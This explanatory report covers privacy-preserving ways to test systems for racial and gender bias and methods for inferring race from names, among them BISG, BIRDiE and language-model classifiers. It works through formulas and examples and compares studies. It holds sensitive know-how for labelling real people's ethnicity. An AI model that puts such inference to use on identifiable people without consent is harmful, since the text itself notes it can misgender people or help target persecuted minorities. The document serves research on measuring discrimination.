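The United States has about 260 million adults. For a first name held by 1 in 5,000 people and a surname held by 1 in 2,000, the result is:

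260,000,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/2,000 = 26

The true number is often higher, because names are not independent. Parents tend to choose first names that are common in their own community, and testers usually pair a first name and a surname associated with the same group. In the extreme case, everyone with either name is Black. If the two names are independent among Black adults, who are about 12.1% of the total, the expected number of namesakes is:

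26 ÷ 0.121 ≈ 215

Having many namesakes is safer than having one, since nobody could tell which of 215 people an invented application describes. Two very rare names are also fairly safe together, because probably nobody has both. The probability that exactly one living adult has the name is highest when the expected number is 1. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events occur, gives that probability as:

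P(exactly one namesake) = 1 × e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

A tester who invents 100 names of this kind can expect about 37 of them to belong to exactly one living adult.

A real person who shares a name with an invented applicant is not harmed if the tester reports only averages. The person could be harmed if the tester published a model's comments about an aggressive or incompetent applicant under that full name. The shared name could also distort the result, because a model with access to a search engine might find and use the real person's profile. Testers can avoid most of these problems by using first names alone, since a first name held by 1 in 5,000 people belongs to about 52,000 adults.

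### Real people who have stated their group

Public officials who have published their own race or sex are the easiest source of real names. But most minority groups have few such officials, and a tester cannot recruit more. Officials are also older and better known than most people. That matters little for masking software, but a language model may respond to what it has learned about a senator instead of to the name.

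To see how many people a test needs, suppose that software misses 20% of one group's names and 25% of another's, and that the tester tries each person's name once. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Mansfield and colleagues' list of members of Congress had only 56 Black members.

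Volunteers could provide enough names, but recruiting them is slow. Only 14% of the social scientists whom Lockhart and colleagues contacted stated their gender, race and ethnicity. At that response rate, a team inviting American adults at random would need about 64,000 invitations to find 1,090 Black volunteers, and about 1.1 million to find as many American Indian or Alaska Native volunteers.

The people who respond may also differ from those who do not, especially if people with the most to fear from exposure decline. A team that collects names and identities cannot publish the file without recreating the privacy problem, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the test with the same names.

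Research panels avoid names. Tonneau and colleagues drew 50 sets of four conversations from each of two chat collections, CAD and PRISM. Each set had one conversation each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. In CAD, many participants had started from the same opening message, so the researchers could compare conversations on similar topics. They could not do this with PRISM and had to assemble the sets artificially.

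A panel can capture differences in how people write, which a name-substitution test misses. But people who know that researchers will read their chats may avoid the medical or financial questions they would ask in private. Fifty conversations per group is also a small sample, even if a researcher can combine each one with thousands of questions.

Old records raise fewer privacy concerns, because most of the people in them are dead. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* traces its name tables back to a 1909 report on the "surnames of the white population" in the 1790 census. Individual American census returns become public after 72 years, so the newest available are from 1950. They would be poor test data for a modern system, because many of the names are out of fashion. Census takers in 1950 also usually recorded race themselves, so the race labels are generally not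 self-reported.

### Measuring gaps without seeing anyone's answer

A company can also measure how its system treats different groups without learning any user's race. In 2022 Meta began inviting some American Instagram users to state their race or ethnicity in a survey by the polling company YouGov. Each outside research partner held only part of every encrypted answer, and Meta was to receive only combined results.

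The underlying technique is called secret sharing. In a simple version, the survey company codes each Black user as 1 and everyone else as 0. For a Black user, it might send a random number, such as 417,233, to one institution and 582,768 to another. Each number looks random on its own, but together they add up to 1,000,001, which leaves 1 after the institutions subtract whole millions.

To count the Black users who had a post removed, each institution adds up its numbers for all the users whose posts the system removed. Adding the two sums gives the count. Doing the same for all users gives the total number of Black users, and dividing the first count by the second gives the removal rate for Black users.

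Totals can still expose individuals. If a total is 12 with a certain user included and 11 without her, the difference reveals her answer. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each total. With the most common type of noise, the typical error in a count is:

standard deviation = √2 ÷ ε

The organisation chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy and more noise. If ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, which changes the removal rate by about 0.14 percentage points in a group of 2,000 users and about 14 points in a group of 20. The smallest groups get the least precise results, as they do with public officials and minimum counts.

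This kind of measurement covers real users, with their differences in writing and interests. But it needs a large company's cooperation, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement to check the result. By contrast, anyone can run a name-substitution test on a public chatbot.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not cover invented people or tables of counts from which nobody can identify an individual.

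It is less clear when a real person's name counts as data that reveal ethnic origin. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law under which an authority published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that the court extended the special protection to any data that may indirectly reveal such facts, including ethnic origin. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the court's description of such inference as "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

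Read literally, the ruling could apply to any customer list, since many surnames suggest an ethnic origin. The ICO, which applies the UK's own version of the GDPR, takes a narrower view and allows a company to hold customers' names without meeting the stricter conditions. But a company that intends to infer ethnicity from the names, or to treat people differently because of such an inference, is processing special category data, however uncertain the inference is. By this standard, a company needs a legal exception to check for bias by looking up its customers in a name table, but not to put the table's names into invented applications.

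Developers may need data on people's ethnicity to find discrimination, but the GDPR generally forbids them to process it. The EU's AI Act contains a separate permission for bias testing. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) analyses this provision in light of the conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

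The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and is the first formal set of changes to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation justifies this with the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could unfairly shut some groups out of public services.

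*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively. The organisation must pseudonymise and secure the data, restrict and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the requirement of strict necessity.

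Under the condition about other data, a company may not use its customers' ethnicity to find a bias that a name-substitution test with invented people can find. A company that wants to use real records could argue that names are not enough, and Tonneau and colleagues' finding that names and dialect can lead to different conclusions would support that argument. The ban on access by other parties could also hinder outside audits. The article does not specify whether an institution that holds one unreadable share of each answer counts as having access to the data.

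The permission already applies, well before the duties it supports, because Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter. It would have been delayed too if it had stayed in Article 10. Providers can use it to prepare for the rules for high-risk systems, which apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For everyone else, the permission creates no duty to look for bias.

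Changes to the GDPR are still proposals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The GDPR might then not apply to an auditor who received coded records and could not decode them. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

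### American law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's ban, and its rules vary by sector. Outside mortgage lending, federal law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race unless the lender is testing itself for discrimination. Some states, including Virginia and Colorado, require companies to get consent before they process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, but exempt information lawfully available from government records, which can include voter files. An American researcher can therefore obtain the names and self-reported race of millions of Florida voters, while a European researcher would need a specific legal basis to compile a similar file.

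## Guessing real people's race or sex from their names

The same few lines of code can build a labelled name list or label a company's customers. With a threshold of 75%, the code puts the surname Garcia on the Hispanic list. When used on customers, it labels everyone called Garcia as Hispanic, including people who would not describe themselves that way.

Mansfield and colleagues published their templates and sampling code so that others could test software. They set the condition that nobody use the data to label people without consent, but they cannot enforce it. Tzioumis even intended the mortgage table for predicting race, to supplement the surnames and addresses that analysts already used.

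### Adding an address to a surname

American analysts usually infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose 30% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 5,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 20,000 of its White residents. The probability that this person is Black is:

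(0.30 × 0.0002) ÷ (0.30 × 0.0002 + 0.70 × 0.00005) ≈ 63%

If the two neighbourhood figures were the other way round, the probability would be about 10%.

The method assumes, not quite correctly, that within a group a surname gives no information about where someone lives. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The method still works fairly well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that used it to examine car lenders, checked it on mortgage applicants who had stated their race. The CFPB reports in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) that research has found the method more accurate than a surname or an address alone.

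BISG produces probabilities, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* adds them up to estimate the racial mix of claimants in Washington State, and notes that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* instead assigns each borrower to the most probable group and settles 2,752 ties at random.

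### How labels undercount Black people

If each person gets the most probable label for their surname, everyone with a surname held mostly by White people is counted as White. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so this method mislabels Black people as White far more often than it does Asian people.

Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, tested ways of inferring race from names on 1.6 million US-based first authors of scientific articles. With a 90% threshold, every way they tried of combining first names and surnames severely undercounted Black authors compared with adding up the surname probabilities. They also had two people look up the photographs and CVs of 300 authors. The labels for Asian authors were reliable at every threshold from 70% up, but many of those for Black authors were wrong or uncertain below 80%.

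They conclude that nobody should use a threshold to infer race. But their comparison figure is also an estimate, because it applies surname shares from the whole population to scientists. If Black people are underrepresented in science, an author with a given surname is less likely to be Black than the census suggests, so the sum of the probabilities is too high.

Chasalow and colleagues checked estimates from BISG against the self-reported race of Florida voters. Giving each voter the most probable label overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

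### How wrong labels change a gap

Most analysts want to compare how groups fare, and wrong labels usually make the groups look more alike. Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size. An analyst gives 20% of each group the wrong label, and the errors have nothing to do with who gets a loan. The approval rates that the analyst sees are:

labelled as the first group: 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 60% = 68%

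labelled as the second group: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 70% = 62%

The 10-point gap appears as 6 points. Chasalow and colleagues derive the general rule for two groups in one place:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of wrong labels in the first labelled group − share of wrong labels in the second)

The rule holds even if the analyst knows the exact probability for every name and address, as long as the name is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place.

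A name-substitution test does not have this problem, because the system's output depends only on the name. If masking software misses 30% of the names on one list and 20% of those on another, the 10-point gap between the lists is real, no matter who has those names.

Labels can also exaggerate a gap when their errors are related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender therefore approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group. An analyst who labels everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%, so the 40-point gap appears to be 100 points.

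Chen and colleagues wanted to explain a dispute over the CFPB's use of BISG, which had supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics had found that the method seemed to overstate disparities. Using public mortgage data and guessing race from location alone, the researchers found that race labels generally did overstate disparities, by an amount that depended strongly on the threshold for assigning a label. This supports the critics' concern about the method but does not show how far off the estimate was in the car-lending case.

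### Estimating a gap without labelling anyone

Analysts can avoid labels by counting each person partly towards every group, but this can shrink a gap even more. Suppose equal numbers of people have two surnames. The first is 90% Black and 10% White, and the second is 10% Black and 90% White. If 75% of Black people and 25% of White people are registered Democrats, whatever their surname, then 70% of people with the first surname are Democrats and 30% of those with the second. The true gap between Black and White people is 50 points. The two common methods give:

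labels: 70 − 30 = 40 points

probabilities as weights: (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30) − (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30) = 66 − 34 = 32 points

Weighting does worse because it treats the Black and White people who share a surname as equally likely to be Democrats. An analyst can recover the true gap by working out which two rates would produce the figures for both surnames:

0.9 × Black rate + 0.1 × White rate = 70

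0.1 × Black rate + 0.9 × White rate = 30

The solution is 75% and 25%. McCartan and colleagues apply a similar idea to thousands of surnames at once in a method called BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome jointly. They tested it on North Carolina voters, among whom the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. The most popular existing method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

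BIRDiE assumes that surnames do not themselves affect the outcome. That is plausible for party registration, but not for an employer who rejects people because of their names, so analysts cannot rely on BIRDiE to measure the kind of discrimination that a name-substitution test is meant to detect. Weighting is more suitable in that case, because it gives the right answer when race has no further connection with the outcome once name, address and other recorded details are known. McCartan and colleagues say this is more plausible when, for example, a manager reads applications on paper.

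### Language models that label some names and not others

Language models can also guess race or gender from a name. In *Who Gets Counted?* (November 2026), Pipal, Wack and Vogel compared seven older tools with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a third language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which runs on a laptop. They wanted to know whether accurate labels also lead to accurate estimates of group differences.

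The first gender test used 10,000 Chinese names in Roman letters, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous. Genderize.io, a commercial tool, labelled 79% of the names and chose the majority gender for 70% of those. Haiku labelled only 8%, but chose the majority gender for 85% of them. The two did equally well on the 735 names that both labelled, so Haiku's higher score came from labelling only easy names. Gemini did outperform Genderize.io on the names that both labelled, by 88% to 81%. For names split almost evenly between men and women, every tool would have been right about only 51% or 52% of individuals.

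The main test used 19,998 North Carolina voters, with about equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and smaller numbers of others. Among the 17,998 voters in the four largest groups, Haiku labelled half, and 89% of those labels were correct. A program called pyethnicity, trained on voter files, labelled everyone, and 78.5% of its labels were correct. Its accuracy was 94% on the half it was most confident about. Haiku labelled a quarter of the Black voters, so it correctly identified only 17% of that whole group.

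Haiku explicitly refused to classify 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for 29%. In a smaller test, adding the voter's county to the full name reduced the share it labelled from 54% to 31%, although the county makes race easier to guess. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race reduced the share to 1%. Presenting the task as academic research raised the share from 50% to 82%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. Haiku may refuse more often when a request seems to concern an identifiable person, but this experiment cannot distinguish refusals caused by safety training from uncertainty.

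The researchers then used each method to estimate three facts that they could calculate from the voters' own answers and registration records.

| Method | Black share of the sample (%) | Black–White gap in Democratic registration (points) | White–Black gap in average age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 25.0 | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Labels from surname alone | 5.5 | 19.5 | 1.2 |
| Labels from surname and address (BISG) | 22.7 | 28.9 | 1.6 |
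| Labels from pyethnicity | 22.2 | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Labels from Haiku | 9.7 | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Labels from Gemini | 16.1 | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| BISG probabilities as weights | 22.5 | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| BIRDiE with county-level BISG | 22.3 | 54.1 | 4.9 |

Labels from every tool understated the gap in party registration, by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap with each of the three sets of BISG probabilities that the researchers tried.

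The age gap estimated from Haiku's labels was more than twice the true gap, mainly because of the people Haiku didn't label. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were 55 years old on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger than average. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people. When they filled in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's, their estimate of the age gap became almost exact, but that of the party gap got worse.

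These results are a strong argument against judging a tool by its accuracy on just the names it labels. The evidence for BIRDiE is narrower, since both of its tests on party registration used North Carolina voters, and the result depends on how the analyst sets BIRDiE up. When the researchers used surnames alone and let party rates vary by county, it understated the party gap by 12 points. With more precise addresses, every version came within 3 points of the true gap.

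In a third test, the researchers compared the tools' labels with the judgements of a research assistant, who had assessed the race of 300 political scientists from their public profiles. The language models Haiku and Gemini each agreed with the assistant 89% of the time, compared with 80% for a surname tool. After the researchers adjusted for the many hard cases in the sample, Haiku and the surname tool were about equally accurate, and each labelled about two-thirds of the authors.

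### What can happen to the people behind the names

The best-documented harm is misgendering, which Lockhart and colleagues found was far more common for trans and non-binary scholars than for others. Gautam and colleagues cite research in which labelling everyone with an unknown name as male gave the highest accuracy, even though it mislabelled everyone in that group who was not a man.

People may also get a label after declining to give one. In *Triangulating Differential Nonresponse by Race in a Telephone Survey*, researchers wanted to know who had not taken part in a survey, so they had a commercial firm estimate the race of all 27,944 women they had planned to contact. The firm assigned a race code to 26,979 of them. One of its rules recoded a woman as Black if she lived in a mostly Black area and had a surname common in several groups.

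Once a label is in a database, later users may not know that it was a guess. Vogel and Jurafsky's list of authors is one example, and official health data can have the same problem. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets with existing race labels, covering 24 states and Puerto Rico. The labels were wrong for more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. Only some of those labels were statistical guesses, so name-based inference explains only part of the problem.

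The most serious danger is that a government or an armed group could use names to find members of a persecuted minority. Gautam and colleagues warn of this in general terms but describe no case in which name-classifying software led to an attack. The risk is still serious because the technical obstacles are small, as Chasalow and colleagues showed by estimating Lebanese voters' religious sects. Refusals also offer little protection. Haiku refused to classify about a fifth of the North Carolina voters, but Qwen refused only 0.2%, and the older tools have no such safeguard.

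### The case for inferring race anyway

Defenders of inference reply that some disparities would otherwise go undetected. The US tax authority does not collect taxpayers' race, so McCartan and colleagues used BIRDiE on individual tax records. They found that far fewer Black and Hispanic taxpayers than White and Asian ones claim the tax deduction for mortgage interest, a gap that differences in home ownership did not fully explain. A name-substitution test could not have found this disparity, which depends on what real people own and claim and could exist even if the tax authority treated every name alike. Researchers have also used BISG to study lending, policing, eviction and voter turnout, according to Rosenman and colleagues.

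The case for inferring race from names is therefore strongest when an organisation already holds the names, has no record of race, and a group-level answer could change a policy. It is weaker when the organisation could ask people directly. *IDEAL*, a project to improve health data in New York, treats inference as a first step in finding groups that existing records miss, but says it is not a suitable replacement for people's own answers.

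Defenders propose several safeguards:

- **Use the results only for groups.** Kozlowski and colleagues would keep each person as a set of probabilities and never assign a category. They argue that nobody can then identify an individual author's race. But a 94% probability reveals nearly as much as a label, so this works only if the analyst also keeps the individual probabilities private.
- **Keep the guesses out of decisions.** Chen and colleagues note that regulators may use inferred race to assess a lender, but lenders may not use it to decide who gets a loan.
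- **Control access.** The developers of a British tool, described in *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices*, make it available only for research that benefits the public, after an application and a review. McCartan and colleagues kept the tax records in a secure government system and had their results checked for confidential information.
- **Withhold individual labels.** Pipal and colleagues publish only overall results for the political scientists, to protect the people whose race and gender the assistant had judged.

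None of these safeguards gives people the choice about being classified that Mansfield and colleagues ask for, or shows whether the estimates are right. Pipal and colleagues recommend checking the estimates against a smaller sample of people whose identity is known, and reporting how many people in each group the tool failed to label. They know of no tested method like BIRDiE to correct the estimated gap for gender or for names outside the United States, so the check is especially important in those cases. An organisation that wants reliable estimates therefore still has to ask some people how they identify.
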